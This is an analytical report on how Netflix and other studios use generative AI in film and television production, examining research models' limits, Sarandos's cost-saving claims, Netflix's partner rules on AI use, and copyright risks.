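In a similar test of Vista4D, Lin and colleagues designed two or three new camera paths for each of 51 real clips, making 110 combinations. Forty-two people compared Vista4D with five other systems on 30 of these. They preferred it 67% of the time for preserving the original content, 68% for following the camera path and 77% for overall quality.

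Vista4D's measured errors were only about 4% lower than those of the runner-up, GEN3C, on camera position and 2% lower on rotation, yet people chose Vista4D for camera accuracy six times as often. They may have been reacting to visible distortions in GEN3C's pictures even when asked about the camera.

A stricter test used scenes that several real cameras had filmed at once, so the researchers could compare the generated view with a real one. Vista4D scored 14.1 decibels on a standard measure of pixel accuracy, which corresponds to a typical error of about 20% of the full brightness range. The best rival scored 13.1. Even a perfect picture scores badly on this measure if it is shifted slightly to one side. Even so, a director who "reshoots" a scene this way gets a plausible view from the new position but can't count on it matching what a camera there would have recorded.

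### Where generation still fails

A changed face is probably the most damaging fault in a drama. Yuan and colleagues write that many editing models regenerate the whole clip to make one change, which can alter an actor's identity or performance. Vera's separate layers help a lot. When Zheng and colleagues tested models on adding an object to a clip, Vera scored 26.1 decibels for preserving the original, which corresponds to a typical error of roughly 5% of the brightness range. The larger version of VACE scored 10.1 decibels, or roughly 31%.

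The layers also have drawbacks. In background replacement, Vera again preserved more of the original than VACE but scored lower for video quality. The smaller version of Vera is also about three times slower than VACE. The method assumes that very little of the preserved footage is semi-transparent, so glass and water cause problems, and smoke drifting across a football stand probably would too.

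Flicker often starts with bad depth estimates. If the estimated distance to a wall jumps from frame to frame, the generated wall may jump too. Lin and colleagues found that earlier systems, trained mostly on clean depth data, produced flicker and warped shapes on real footage. They trained Vista4D on flawed reconstructions so that it would learn to correct them. But Vista4D has no setting for how closely it follows the point cloud and how much it corrects, which could frustrate artists when the point cloud is right.

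Physical mistakes are easy to find in the VOID comparisons. One system removed a kettlebell from a pillow but left the pillow squashed. Another removed a paint roller, but paint kept appearing on the wall. VOID handled both clips better, but it has trouble when the camera is at an unusual angle or very close to the object.

The clips are also much too short and low in resolution for a series. VOID's last a few seconds. The training clips in *Dataset for Vera* by Zheng, Cheng and colleagues have 49 frames, about three seconds, at 832 × 480 pixels. Lin and colleagues ran all their numerical tests and their viewer study at 672 × 384, about one thirty-second of the pixels in a 4K frame. A fault that nobody notices at that size may be obvious on a large television.

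Exact revisions remain difficult because a diffusion network processes the whole clip at every step. A small change to the prompt can therefore alter parts of the shot that the artist wanted to keep. Effects artists were already complaining about this in 2025. Masks and layers now limit unwanted changes to part of the picture, but the artist still has to regenerate that part and may lose details that were already right.

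TVBEurope's *Netflix tech team publishes two research papers on AI editing* quotes Netflix as saying that its research models Vera and VOID must still overcome several limitations before they reach "production-ready quality". Yuan and colleagues say the work responds to the needs of teams that make trailers, teasers and social media clips, where shots are short and many people watch on a phone. The commercial models that Eyeline uses may well do better, since VOID is built on a fairly small model with 5 billion weights.

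## What the tools did and saved in named productions

Netflix has given savings figures for only two productions, and both came from co-chief executive Ted Sarandos on calls with investors. One covers a single effects sequence in *The Eternaut*, and the other covers 17 minutes of *The American Experiment*. For the other titles in the table, Netflix described only the use of generative AI, sometimes in half a sentence.

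| Title | Use of generative AI | Saving Netflix gave |
|---|---|---|
| *The Eternaut* (Argentina, 2025) | A collapsing building | 10 times faster, no cost figure |
| *Happy Gilmore 2* (US, 2025) | Younger faces in a flashback | None |
| *Billionaires' Bunker* (Spain, 2025) | Ideas for wardrobe and sets | None |
| *Glory* (India, 2026) | "Highly complex sequences" | None |
| *Brasil 70* (Brazil, 2026) | "Highly complex sequences", probably crowds | None |
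| *The American Experiment* (US, 2026) | 17 minutes of "AI-enhanced footage" | Half the time and half the cost |

### A collapsing building in Buenos Aires

Before this year's letter, Netflix's main example was *The Eternaut* (*El Eternauta* in Spanish). Its creators wanted to show a building collapsing in Buenos Aires. Effects artists usually break a 3D model of the building into thousands of pieces, simulate how they fall, and then simulate the dust, which can take hours for each attempt.

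Eyeline and the series' creative team used AI tools to make the sequence. In the *Earnings call transcript* (2025) published by Investing.com, Sarandos said they finished it 10 times faster than they could have with traditional tools and workflows. He added that the cost "wouldn't have been feasible" for a show with that budget.

Sarandos didn't explain how anyone had measured the speed. If nobody made a traditional version, the comparison is with an estimate, such as an effects company's bid or a supervisor's experience. He also didn't say whether he meant calendar days or hours of work. Ten artists can do in two weeks what one artist does in 20, which is 10 times faster, but the production pays for the same number of hours. VFX Voice's *The Evolving Coexistence of Man, Machine and the Art of VFX* describes the generative work on the series as "highly guided by artists", so it did take some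 of their time.

The cost claim, that the old price was too high for this series, is even vaguer. It could be true whether the new price was a tenth or four-fifths of the old one.

Sarandos also called the sequence the first final footage made with generative AI in any Netflix original series or film. But the animated short *Dog and Boy* used AI-generated backgrounds more than two years earlier, so his claim is true only if he was excluding short films or animation.

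He said on the same call that only big-budget productions used to have access to effects such as de-ageing, which makes an actor look younger, and cited the Mexican film *Pedro Páramo* as a sign that this had changed. Three months later, Netflix (2025) told shareholders about the de-aged characters in *Happy Gilmore 2* and the design work on *Billionaires' Bunker*. The tools probably saved little directly on *Billionaires' Bunker*, because a designer's hours cost far less than building a set and filming in it. They could have saved more indirectly if the producers used the generated pictures to reject a set before building it.

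### *Glory* and *Brasil 70*

In its July letter, Netflix didn't say which company made the shots for *Glory*, how many there were or what they cost.

More is known about *Brasil 70*, which had five effects houses and digital stadiums. Netflix named it right after telling shareholders that some productions would have had to leave out key shots without generative AI. A drama about the 1970 World Cup would almost certainly need crowds, but the producers could have filled the stands by older methods, such as crowd-simulation software. Without generative AI, they would more likely have used fewer wide shots or put the stands out of focus than cut the matches. So the tools probably affected how often the director could show a full stadium, and Netflix hasn't said how much that cost.

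A cost comparison for *Brasil 70* could also show a saving that Netflix as a whole didn't make, because Netflix owns two of the five effects houses. An outside firm's price has to cover its software, research and idle weeks. A firm that Netflix owns can charge a production less and leave some of those costs elsewhere in the company's accounts.

### Seventeen minutes of the American Revolution

*The American Experiment* came out on 24 June, shortly before the 250th anniversary of American independence. According to Netflix Tudum's *The American Experiment Marks The Nation’s 250th Anniversary* (2026), Luminant and Playtone produced the five-part documentary, and Brian Knappenberger directed it. It uses interviews and reenactments to cover the period from the Revolution to the first presidency.

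No footage of the 18th century exists, so a documentary about it needs other images. The cheapest option is to move the camera slowly across paintings, maps and letters. Reenactments cost more, and battles with hundreds of soldiers in costume cost much more. The "historical battle sequences" in the July letter most likely come from this series. A still in POV Magazine's *What Place Does Artificial Intelligence Have in Documentaries?* (2026) shows a computer-generated fleet of tall ships under a cloudy sky.

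On the July call, Sarandos said the AI-enhanced footage gave the series a broader scope, which "just wouldn't have been feasible before". "AI-enhanced" could describe an entirely generated fleet or 20 real reenactors with a generated army behind them. He didn't say how much of the footage was of each kind, or who made it.

The share of the series can be estimated roughly from its running time. Netflix's *The American Experiment* page lists the fourth episode at 72 minutes and the fifth at 87. A Guardian review quoted in Broadcast's *It feels like the televisual equivalent of consuming a kale smoothie* says all five last more than an hour, and Common Sense Media's *Parents' Guide to The American Experiment* says episodes can run up to 90 minutes. The first three episodes therefore total between 180 and 270 minutes, and the whole series between 339 and 429.

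| Length of each of the first three episodes | Whole series | Share of 17 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 339 minutes | 5.0% |
| 79.5 minutes (the average of the last two) | 397.5 minutes | 4.3% |
| 90 minutes | 429 minutes | 4.0% |

The AI-enhanced footage makes up 4% to 5% of the series, or about three and a half minutes per episode. At five seconds a shot, that is about 200 shots across the series, which is still a lot of effects work for a documentary.

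### "Half the cost of previous options"

According to the transcript from S&P Global Market Intelligence, Sarandos said the 17 minutes "were produced twice as fast and at half the cost of previous ...". He didn't say what the previous options were.

POV Magazine takes them to be dramatic recreation or animation. They could also include conventional computer graphics, or a licence to reuse battle scenes from an older film. These differ so much in price that half the cost of one may be more than the full cost of another. Suppose a battle would cost $4 million to stage, $2 million to make with conventional computer graphics and $1 million to animate. An AI-generated battle for $2 million would cost half as much as the staged one, the same as the one made with conventional graphics and twice as much as the animated one.

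Press coverage made the baseline even less clear. Lang (2026), in *Netflix Says GenAI Was Used On Around 300 Titles In 2026*, wrote "other available methods", which suggests today's alternatives, while "previous options" could also mean what such work used to cost. The headline of *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary* (Gerut, 2026) includes "at half the cost" but no baseline.

The reported savings also depend on which costs Netflix counted. The cost of a generated shot should include the versions that the artists threw away, the computing, the compositing, and the time a historian spends checking the uniforms. It should arguably also include a share of the cost of developing the tools. Netflix reports technology and development separately from the cost of its content, and spent almost $2 billion on it in the first half of 2026, 19% more than a year earlier. Most of that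 spending is unrelated to effects, but if it includes the engineers who build production tools, a production could report half the cost without counting them.

Netflix bought InterPositive in the first quarter, when it recorded $586 million of acquisitions. Sarandos didn't say whether *The American Experiment* used InterPositive's software, and the purchase probably came too late to matter much for a series released in June.

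"Twice as fast" has a similar problem. Finishing the sequences in three months instead of six, for example, would bring the series out three months earlier only if everything else was waiting for them. Knappenberger interviewed dozens of politicians and historians, and the editors may well have been cutting those interviews while the artists worked.

Sarandos also chose this example from roughly 300 titles for an audience of investors. If savings of half were typical, he would probably have given an average. The figure seems to show what generative AI can save on a suitable job. This one was suitable because the scenes have no surviving footage to match and few famous faces that need to look convincing in close-up.

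The filmmakers would know best what they would have done otherwise, but they have said little about it in public. *7 Revelatory Moments from The American Experiment Documentary* (Pozirekides, 2026), Netflix's interview with Knappenberger, covers his interviewees, the choice of Martin Sheen to read Washington's words, and the 33 members of the public who read other historical texts. He doesn't mention generative AI in it. The claim about scope therefore relies on Netflix, which paid for the series.

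### What critics thought of the images

POV Magazine's critic, who is hostile to generative AI in documentaries, found little wrong with how the footage looks. The generated crowds and stock-style shots pass quickly, and the critic thought viewers would have no reason to question them. In the same article, the critic is much harsher about *Kathni Karni Ek Si*, an Indian short film unrelated to Netflix, finding its AI-generated Gandhi uncanny and comparing him to the animated characters in *The Polar Express*. The difference isn't surprising, since a distant fleet is much easier to generate than a famous face that has to talk.

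But the critic also argued that generative AI has so far given film only lower costs, and that these savings come from employing fewer people. This conflicts with Sarandos's claim that the tools expanded the series. Even convincing footage could add little if paintings would have told the story just as well.

In the passages that Broadcast quotes, Lucy Mangan of The Guardian found the series sincere and rather too careful, and Carol Midgley of The Times called it punchy and cerebral. Neither passage mentions the images. Reviews usually appear around a release, and Sarandos didn't disclose the 17 minutes until three weeks later, so the reviewers may not have known about them. Their silence suggests that the footage wasn't bad enough to distract them, but is little evidence of whether it was good.

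POV Magazine also mentions *Brasil 70*, which it wrongly calls a documentary series, but it doesn't assess the stadiums.

### From one effect to a whole budget

Halving the cost of visual effects reduces the total cost of a production by much less than half, because the actors, sets, crew, locations and music cost as much as before. If a series spent $5 million of a $50 million budget on visual effects, halving that cost would save $2.5 million, or 5% of the budget.

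Even a 5% saving depends on every effect getting cheaper. Generative AI may help with a crowd or a skyline but not with a creature that has to act. The table shows how the saving changes with the share of the budget spent on effects and the share of effects work that halves in cost. All the percentages are illustrative.

| Effects as a share of the budget | Saving if all effects work halves in cost | Saving if a third of it does |
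|---|---|---|
| 2% (a talk-heavy drama) | 1% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 5% | 1.7% |
| 30% (a fantasy series) | 15% | 5% |

The saving on *The American Experiment* depends on how much more a minute of naval battle would have cost than a minute of interview. If every minute of the series had cost the same, the 17 minutes of battle would have taken up 4.3% of the conventional budget, and halving their cost would have saved about 2%. If a minute of battle had cost 10 times as much as a minute of interview, the 17 minutes would have taken up about 31% of the budget, and the saving would have been about 15%.

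Netflix expects to spend up to $20 billion in cash on content this year, including licensed titles, live events and many programmes with hardly any effects. Because of this, 5% of the total, or $1 billion, isn't a sensible estimate of what generative AI saves.

### Shots that would otherwise have been cut

The claim that some productions would otherwise have left out key shots is plausible, because scripts often include more than the budget allows and producers drop effects shots when the bids come in. But the tools save no money on shots that would have been dropped, so the more such shots there are, the smaller the savings.

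Suppose, using invented prices, that the 17 minutes cost $2 million with generative AI and would have cost $4 million by conventional means. The tools saved $2 million only if the filmmakers would otherwise have made the same footage conventionally.

| What they would have done without generative AI | Spending without it | Spending with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made all 17 minutes conventionally | $4 million | $2 million | $2 million less |
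| Made half of them and dropped the rest | $2 million | $2 million | None |
| Shown paintings and maps instead | $0.5 million | $2 million | $1.5 million more |
| Dropped all 17 minutes | $0 | $2 million | $2 million more |

"Half the cost" is accurate in every row, but only the first row shows a production spending less than it otherwise would have. In the last row, the production spends $2 million on footage it would otherwise have done without. That may be an excellent use of the money, and viewers get a bigger series, but the production has no savings to spend on anything else.

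Sarandos said the expanded scope of *The American Experiment* "wouldn't have been feasible before," which puts that title somewhere in the lower rows. His comments about the building in *The Eternaut* put that series there too. He also mentioned cost savings in the same answer as the 17 minutes, but he may have meant different shots, since a production can save money on effects it would have made anyway and spend some of it on extra ones. Netflix hasn't said how the savings compare with the extra spending, for any one title or for all 300.

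Production records could show whether the tools restored a cut scene, led to a new one, or lowered the price of one already planned in a particular series. If an early script has a sea battle, an effects company bids $800,000 for it, and the producers cut it before anyone suggests generative AI, then the tools allowed the producers to restore it. If nobody thought of the battle until the tools were available, it is an addition. If the producers had already accepted the bid, the difference in price is a saving.

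### Whether the savings go into more content

Sarandos told analysts that the savings "will likely be reinvested into more content on the service". He gave no amount and no date.

Netflix is spending more on content. Gerut reports that its spending rose from $16.2 billion in 2024 to $17.1 billion in 2025 and could reach up to $20 billion this year. The cash flow statement in the July letter also shows an increase. In the first half of 2026, Netflix added $9.8 billion to its content assets and paid off a little of what it already owed for content, for a total of about $9.9 billion in cash. That is 24% more than the total of about $8.0 billion for the first half of 2025.

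This is a different measure from the 10% rise in content expense that Sarandos forecast on the call. Netflix amortises the cost of a title, spreading it over several years, and content expense is the part it charges to the current year. A saving on a production filming now would reduce cash spending before it reduced content expense.

But higher spending doesn't show that any of the money came from savings from generative AI. Netflix's revenue is growing by 13% to 14% this year, which pays for many new programmes, and live events alone cost about $1 billion. Savings from generative AI would be hard to see next to sums this large. If each of the 300 titles saved $1 million, the total would be $300 million, which is 1.5% of the $20 billion in spending and about a tenth of the increase since last year. Even $1 million per title is probably generous, because a title may be counted among the 300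 for using generative AI on a single mood board.

The savings could just as easily have gone into profit. Netflix kept 34.6% of its revenue as operating profit in the third quarter, up from 28.2% a year earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Netflix Q3 2026* (2026). Most of that increase is due to a charge of about $619 million over a Brazilian tax dispute, which lowered profit in the third quarter of 2025. The charge also inflates the 44% rise in quarterly profit reported in *Netflix posts higher Q3 profit but revenue growth worries pull shares lower* (Ortutay and Chapman, 2026). Without the charge, the earlier margin would have been about 33.6%, so the real improvement was about one percentage point, or about $130 million a quarter. That is more than the hypothetical savings of $75 million a quarter.

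Savings on effects may also have gone to shareholders. Netflix spent $4.7 billion buying back shares in the second quarter, its largest quarterly total. It says it reinvests in the business first and returns only excess cash to shareholders. A $2.8 billion fee from the collapse of its deal for Warner Bros. helped pay for the buybacks, so they aren't evidence that the savings went to shareholders. Because all the money goes into the same accounts, company totals can't show where the savings went.

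To confirm Sarandos's claim, Netflix would have to publish figures for individual productions. For a sample of titles, it could give the effects budget from before generative AI was part of the plan and the final cost of the effects, including tools and discarded work. It would then need to show what happened to the difference. If the production spent the money on extra shots, Netflix reinvested it, but subscribers got a more elaborate series rather than an additional one. "More content on the service" suggests more titles or more hours, which would require the money to go back to the executives who commission new programmes.

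An outsider could try a rougher test by measuring how many hours of new series and films Netflix releases per dollar it spends making them. If generative AI is freeing money for more content, this figure should rise over the next few years, after adjusting for wages and the mix of programmes. The July letter gives only total content spending, which includes licences and live events, so Netflix would first have to report the cost of its own productions separately.

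## The rules Netflix sets for productions

A company producing a Netflix series must tell Netflix how it plans to use generative AI, and it generally needs written approval before using generated material that will appear on screen. Netflix published these rules in *Using Generative AI in Content Production* in August 2025, a month after it told investors about the building in *The Eternaut*. The document is listed first among the top articles in Netflix's help centre for partners.

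The rules seem to have changed little since then. Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, copied out the five main conditions that November, and they match the ones TV Technology printed when it reported on the new document. A copy on a website of Kapernikov, a company unconnected with Netflix, has the same conditions and examples. It probably dates from 2026, because a search result from February 2026 appears below it.

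In June 2026, Marketing-Interactive's *Netflix sets guardrails for AI use in content production* quoted the duty to report in its original wording. The article leaves out the condition that generated material must be temporary, but the journalist probably just shortened the list, since the condition about secure software is missing too. Dropping the condition on temporary material would have been a big change to Netflix's rules.

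### Reporting, checking and approval

As a first step, Netflix expects partners to tell their Netflix contact about "any intended use of GenAI", whether for a mood board or a battle scene. "Intended" means that they should do this before the work begins.

The producer then checks the plan against five conditions. The examples of failure in the table are illustrations, not Netflix's own.

| Condition | A use that would fail it |
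|---|---|
| The output doesn't copy or closely recreate protected work | A poster that looks like a famous photograph |
| The tool doesn't store, reuse or train on the production's material | A free image generator that learns from uploads |
| The tool runs in a secure company environment, where possible | An artist's personal account |
| The generated material is temporary | A stadium crowd in the finished episode |
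| Nobody uses AI to replace performances or union-covered work without consent | A synthetic voice for a small speaking part |

If the plan meets all five conditions, telling the Netflix contact "may be sufficient". If it fails one, or the producer isn't sure, the producer has to ask the contact for guidance and may need written approval.

Productions always need written approval for some uses of generative AI, including any that involve final deliverables, a performer's likeness, personal data or other people's intellectual property. They also need it for main characters and for settings or visual elements that are central to the story. Netflix gives the example of a second killer doll for the red light/green light game in *Squid Game*. Approval is also required for a fake news report in which a real journalist says something they never said, even if the report only plays in the background.

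A producer who can't meet one of the five conditions has to ask Netflix, which can still approve the use. Broadcast reported that productions should follow the conditions "in all cases", but that would keep every generated image out of finished episodes, and *Brasil 70* would have broken the rules. The A.V. Club's *Alright, let's dig into Netflix's new generative AI guidelines* more accurately sums up the policy as asking for permission rather than forgiveness. The A.V. Club found only one absolute ban, on giving Netflix's data to outsiders, though Netflix allows exceptions to this too if it has explicitly approved them.

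The producer therefore decides first whether the conditions are met, and Netflix makes the later decisions. A chart at the end of the document helps the producer decide. According to Marketing Mind, it runs from low-risk brainstorming, which Netflix approves, to uses such as creating characters or replicating performers, which the producer has to escalate. The contact can then bring in Netflix's lawyers. Netflix doesn't explain how they weigh a request, whether a producer can appeal or how long they take, though a slow answer could matter as much as a refusal on a tight schedule.

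### Scripts, footage and training

The rules on data mainly protect unreleased material. Without explicit approval, partners may not enter scripts, production images, unreleased footage or personal details of the cast and crew into an AI tool. A writer who pastes the script of a final episode into a public chatbot for a summary would break this rule, even if the production uses none of the chatbot's text.

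Netflix has agreements with some software companies that stop them from capturing, reselling or training on what partners enter into their tools. Partners still have to consult Netflix before using these tools with sensitive material such as contracts or an actor's likeness. With any other tool, the partner is responsible for reading the terms. Netflix warns that the wrong type of licence could expose confidential material, since the same program may train on a free user's uploads but not on a paying company's.

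Effects work often passes through several programs, as in the hypothetical stadium shot. Netflix requires every step to meet its standards, so a single careless upload to a free image-enlarging tool would violate them. Netflix also tells production companies to use the guidance when assessing effects firms they want to hire.

Read literally, the ban on tools that train on production data also rules out fine-tuning a model on a series' own footage, unless Netflix approves. But TheWrap described InterPositive's software, which Netflix owns, as doing this kind of fine-tuning. Netflix probably wants to keep its footage out of other companies' models but allow training that it controls. Partners also need legal clearance before they train a model on work by outside artists or performers.

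When a model is trained to alter a performance, the production may use it only for that production and within the work agreed with the performer. Anyone who wants to use it in another series, or even in a pitch, needs the express consent of everyone involved. This limit would not apply to a model trained only on how a series is lit, though training it would still need approval.

### A mood board

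A production designer might generate 30 pictures of an underground living room to show a director. If the designer uses a tool that Netflix has an agreement with, describes the room without naming an artist or pasting in the script, and the pictures won't appear on screen, telling the Netflix contact should be enough.

Small changes can complicate even this use. If the designer asks for a room "inspired by" a particular photograph, the output may resemble it too closely. Netflix cites a prompt that refers to Steve McCurry's portrait *Afghan Girl* as an example of what to avoid without permission. If the designer hangs one of the generated pictures, framed, on the wall of the set, it becomes part of the final deliverable.

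The condition about union-covered work is harder to apply. Netflix asks partners not to "replace or materially impact" this work without the proper approvals or agreements. In the US, a union represents many of the illustrators who draw concept art for films. Thirty AI-generated pictures might replace a week of an illustrator's work or an afternoon of searching for photographs online, and Netflix doesn't explain how to tell which.

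### A poster that matters to the plot

In a crime series, a suspect claims to have been at a concert on Friday. A detective notices a poster behind the bar that gives the concert's date as Thursday. The art department wants to generate the poster with AI.

The art department has to tell Netflix about the poster early because it will appear in the finished episode. Netflix considers some generated props incidental, such as a historical document glimpsed in the background, but this poster contributes to the story. The art department can use generative AI for ideas and mock-ups, but the final version should have "meaningful human input" and go through legal review.

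Netflix doesn't define meaningful human input. Correcting the date on a generated poster would probably not be enough. A designer who looks at ten generated posters and then draws a new one clearly meets the standard, and one who keeps the generated picture but redraws the band in it and sets all the type probably does too.

The rules are less clear for a poster that doesn't matter to the plot. Cartoon Brew counts incidental posters as low-risk, but also says that any generated prop shown on screen needs written approval. The guidance supports both descriptions, because Netflix requires written approval for output that includes final deliverables but treats some background items more leniently. The safest reading is that an incidental poster still needs approval but should get it easily.

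The timing of legal approval matters more for a prop than for most effects, because the prop has to be on set when the crew films the scene. If Netflix's lawyers reject an AI-generated poster a month later, someone has to replace it in every shot, which could easily cost more than hiring a designer would have.

### A change to an actor's line

During editing, the producers of the same series decide that the suspect should say "I met her once" instead of "I never met her". They could bring the actor back to record the new line, then use AI to match the actor's mouth to it. They could also generate the voice with AI.

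Netflix gives the first method as an example of a significant alteration to a performance. It warns that even subtle edits to a performance's tone or intent can have legal consequences, and this edit turns a denial into an admission. The second method also creates a digital replica, because viewers would recognise the actor's voice in a line the actor never spoke. For either method, producers need the actor's consent and Netflix's written approval.

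The amount of consent needed depends on how far the result departs from what the actor agreed to perform:

| Change | The actor's consent |
|---|---|
| Removing traffic noise or correcting the pitch of a word | Generally not needed |
| Using a replica of the voice to restore a scripted line that the microphone missed | Needed to create the replica, but not again to use it for this line |
| Generating a new, unscripted line | Needed |
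| Using the same voice model in another series | Needed separately, along with that of everyone else involved |

Netflix also does not require further consent when a replica does something too dangerous for a person, or when nobody could recognise the performer, for example behind a mask. These exceptions apply only to the performer's consent, and the production still has to tell Netflix what it is doing.

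Small changes are the hard cases. A production can usually make continuity fixes without asking the actor, and the dialogue can stay "substantially as scripted" after an editor changes "six o'clock" to "seven o'clock". But if the story includes a murder at half past six, the change matters a great deal, and a sensible producer would ask the actor first.

An actor's consent is also partly a legal matter. Since January 2025, a California law has made some contract terms on digital replicas unenforceable if they lack a reasonably specific description of the intended use and the performer had no lawyer or union negotiating for them. Productions also have to follow union contracts. The US terms may soon change because the actors' union SAG-AFTRA has reached a tentative agreement with Netflix, according to Fuster (2026) in *SAG-AFTRA Reaches Tentative Deal With Netflix on Stand-Alone Contract*.

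### Who owns a generated image

Netflix's business depends on being able to stop others from copying its series. In the US, copyright protects only work with a human author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture with his AI system as its sole author, and a federal appeals court ruled against him in March 2025. In March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

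Productions rarely work like that, since people write the prompts, choose among the results and edit them. In January 2025, the US Copyright Office published the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*. It concluded that prompts alone generally don't give a person enough control over a picture to make them its author, however many times they revise the wording. But people can own what they contribute themselves, including a drawing that remains recognisable in the output, creative changes to the output, and the way they select and arrange generated pieces. The Office decides case by case, and it doesn't refuse protection just because a human artist used AI as an assistant.

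In the stadium shot, copyright would protect the filmed striker, the 50 extras and the composition. It might not protect a generated spectator in the fortieth row, but hardly anyone would want to copy one. The episode as a whole would still have copyright, so uploading it to a pirate site would still be infringement.

People copy characters separately from the film. If a designer typed a sentence and a model produced the second *Squid Game* doll, Netflix might be unable to use copyright to stop other companies from selling copies, though it might still have a trademark claim. This is a good reason to be stricter about main characters than about background signs. It also explains the rule about meaningful human input, since a designer who redraws a poster gives Netflix something to own.

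Copyright registration gives Netflix another reason to want productions to report their use of generative AI. The Copyright Office asks applicants to identify AI-generated material that is more than trivial and to leave it out of their claim. Netflix can't do that accurately if an artist at a subcontractor has generated part of a shot without telling anyone.

### Output that resembles someone else's work

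The other legal risk is that a generated image infringes someone's copyright. In the US, a production can be liable even if it copied by accident. An artist might generate a poster without having seen the photograph it resembles. But the photograph may have been in the model's training data, and the photographer's lawyer would certainly point that out.

Copyright protects a particular picture but not a style, so a room can have the mood of a photographer's work without infringing. Netflix is stricter in places. It tells partners not to train a model on an artist's past work to imitate that artist unless someone has cleared the rights, probably because training involves copying the work. Whether that copying is legal in the US depends on a doctrine called fair use, and courts have reached different results in different cases.

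Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, which makes an AI image generator, in June 2025. Their complaint placed Midjourney's pictures of characters such as Darth Vader beside the originals. Warner Bros. Discovery filed a similar suit against Midjourney that September, and in the same month all three studios sued MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo AI. The studios objected both to the use of their films in training and to the images the generators produced. By early 2026, no court had decided whether either company had infringed their copyrights.

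Midjourney defended its training as fair use and replied that people at the studios were themselves subscribers. Those subscriptions don't settle whether Midjourney's pictures infringe, but a studio would be embarrassed to learn about them from the other side's lawyers. A rule that requires every contractor to report its tools makes that less likely.

Netflix wasn't a plaintiff in these suits, but it has taken the same side. In February 2026 it threatened to sue ByteDance over videos of Netflix characters made with the generator Seedance 2.0. But its own effects company, Eyeline, works partly with other companies' video models. If courts decide that training those models was illegal, the developers would face most of the claims. Netflix would still be at risk over any finished shot that looked too much like someone else's film, which is why its conditions cover the output as well as the tool.

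### Enforcement

Mark Lezama, a copyright litigator at the law firm Knobbe Martens, said in comments published by the firm that the guidance could reduce Netflix's legal and reputational risk, but that its effectiveness would depend on whether partners comply.

Netflix's guidance includes no audits or penalties. Its private contracts with production companies may include both. In a typical contract of this kind, the producer promises that the work infringes nobody's rights and agrees to pay if it does. That promise would give the producer a reason to be careful about a copied poster, but less reason to report the use of AI for a mood board, because failing to report it would cause nobody a loss.

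Breaches are also hard to detect. Once a compositor has matched the colours and added grain, a reviewer may not be able to tell whether a background came from a generative model, a painter or a photograph. Netflix could ask effects firms to keep the intermediate files, but someone would have to check them.

Effects firms have reasons both to report their use of generative AI and to hide it. A firm that reports a use may have to wait for an answer while a rival continues working without reporting. But Netflix is a very large customer, and a firm caught hiding a use could lose far more than it gained. Large firms with a reputation to protect probably comply more often than a freelancer three subcontracts down, who may never have seen the rules.

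### Whether the reports supply the count of 300

Since August 2025, Netflix's partners have had to report every intended use of generative AI, so Netflix should have a list of productions it could count. This is the most likely source of the figure of 300, but Netflix hasn't confirmed it.

If the figure comes from these reports, it leaves out unreported uses, but it could also include titles that didn't end up using generative AI, because partners report what they intend to do and some will have changed their minds. A designer might report a plan to generate set ideas and then draw them by hand, and the title would still count unless someone corrected the record. Outsiders can't tell which error is larger.

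Netflix included concept work in its description of GenAI workflows, which suggests that the 300 productions are all those that reported using generative AI, not only those that received written approval. Approval mainly concerns finished images, performers and sensitive data, so a count of approvals would leave out most titles that used generative AI just for mood boards, and 300 would be a much more impressive number.

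Netflix probably used "GenAI workflows" in its shareholder letter to mean any use of generative AI. Its guidance uses a similar term, "custom GenAI workflow", for a chain of several tools or models. If the letter's term had that narrower meaning, a designer who used one image generator wouldn't count. But the letter leaves out the word "custom", and investors had no reason to know the guidance's definition.

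## How far other studios have gone

Amazon, Disney, Paramount, Sony and Lionsgate have all used generative AI or made deals with its developers, but none appears to have published a count comparable to Netflix's. Netflix can count its titles because its partners have to report their use of the technology. It has disclosed more than its rivals but does not necessarily use generative AI more.

### The large American studios

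Amazon has come closest to giving a figure, though only for one series. The biblical drama *House of David* used about 70 AI-generated shots in its first season and more than 350 in its second, which came out in October 2025. Under Netflix's method, all of those shots would add one title to the count, or two if seasons count separately. In early 2026, Amazon's film and television arm was setting up a unit called AI Studio to develop production tools and test them with outside partners.

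In December 2025 Disney agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and to license more than 200 characters for OpenAI's video generator, Sora. The deal, Disney's biggest, fell through when OpenAI dropped Sora in March 2026. It was mainly meant to let the public make short clips and had little to do with how Disney makes films. Less is known about Disney's use of AI in its own productions. The Marvel series *Secret Invasion* had an AI-generated title sequence in 2023, and Disney reportedly prepared a digital replica of Dwayne Johnson for the live-action *Moana* but left it out.

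Paramount outbid Netflix for Warner Bros. Discovery in February 2026. The combined business's best-known use of generative AI is an older Warner project, a version of *The Wizard of Oz* for the Sphere, a giant wraparound screen in Las Vegas. Google's models sharpened the 1939 picture and extended it far beyond the original frame.

Tony Vinciquerra, then Sony's film chief, told investors in 2024 that the studio planned to use AI to make films and television more efficiently. A year later, Sony's anime service Crunchyroll showed German subtitles that contained the words "ChatGPT said". Crunchyroll blamed an outside vendor. A company that doesn't know what its vendors use would struggle to produce an accurate count of its AI use.

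Lionsgate made the most ambitious deal with an AI developer. In September 2024 it agreed to let Runway, which makes video generators, train a custom model on its library of films and series. TheWrap reported a year later that the library was too small and that rights to actors' likenesses were also a problem.

### South Korea's shortage of money

Much more detail is available about South Korea, where Lee spoke in October and where the film industry is in trouble. According to UPI's *CJ ENM premieres AI-hybrid film as Korea movie industry seeks answers*, cinema admissions fell 13.8% in 2025 and revenue from domestic films fell 39.4%. The culture minister said commercial Korean productions had dropped from around 60 a year to about 20.

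Korean companies have taken up generative AI quickly. *Korea Rents The Pipeline*, by Park (2026), a producer at the broadcaster MBC, cites a government agency's survey in which 32.1% of companies were using generative AI by the end of 2025, up from 7.8% at the end of 2023. Only 2.9% had their own generative system. Park contrasts this with Netflix, which bought InterPositive and kept its software off the market.

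The entertainment group CJ ENM has joined an AI alliance with Google and about 18 companies and universities. Another producer, Studio Dragon, says that work that once cost billions of won now costs millions, but it names no titles or tools. That would be a saving of around 99.9%, so the claim probably describes a few extreme cases, if it is meant literally.

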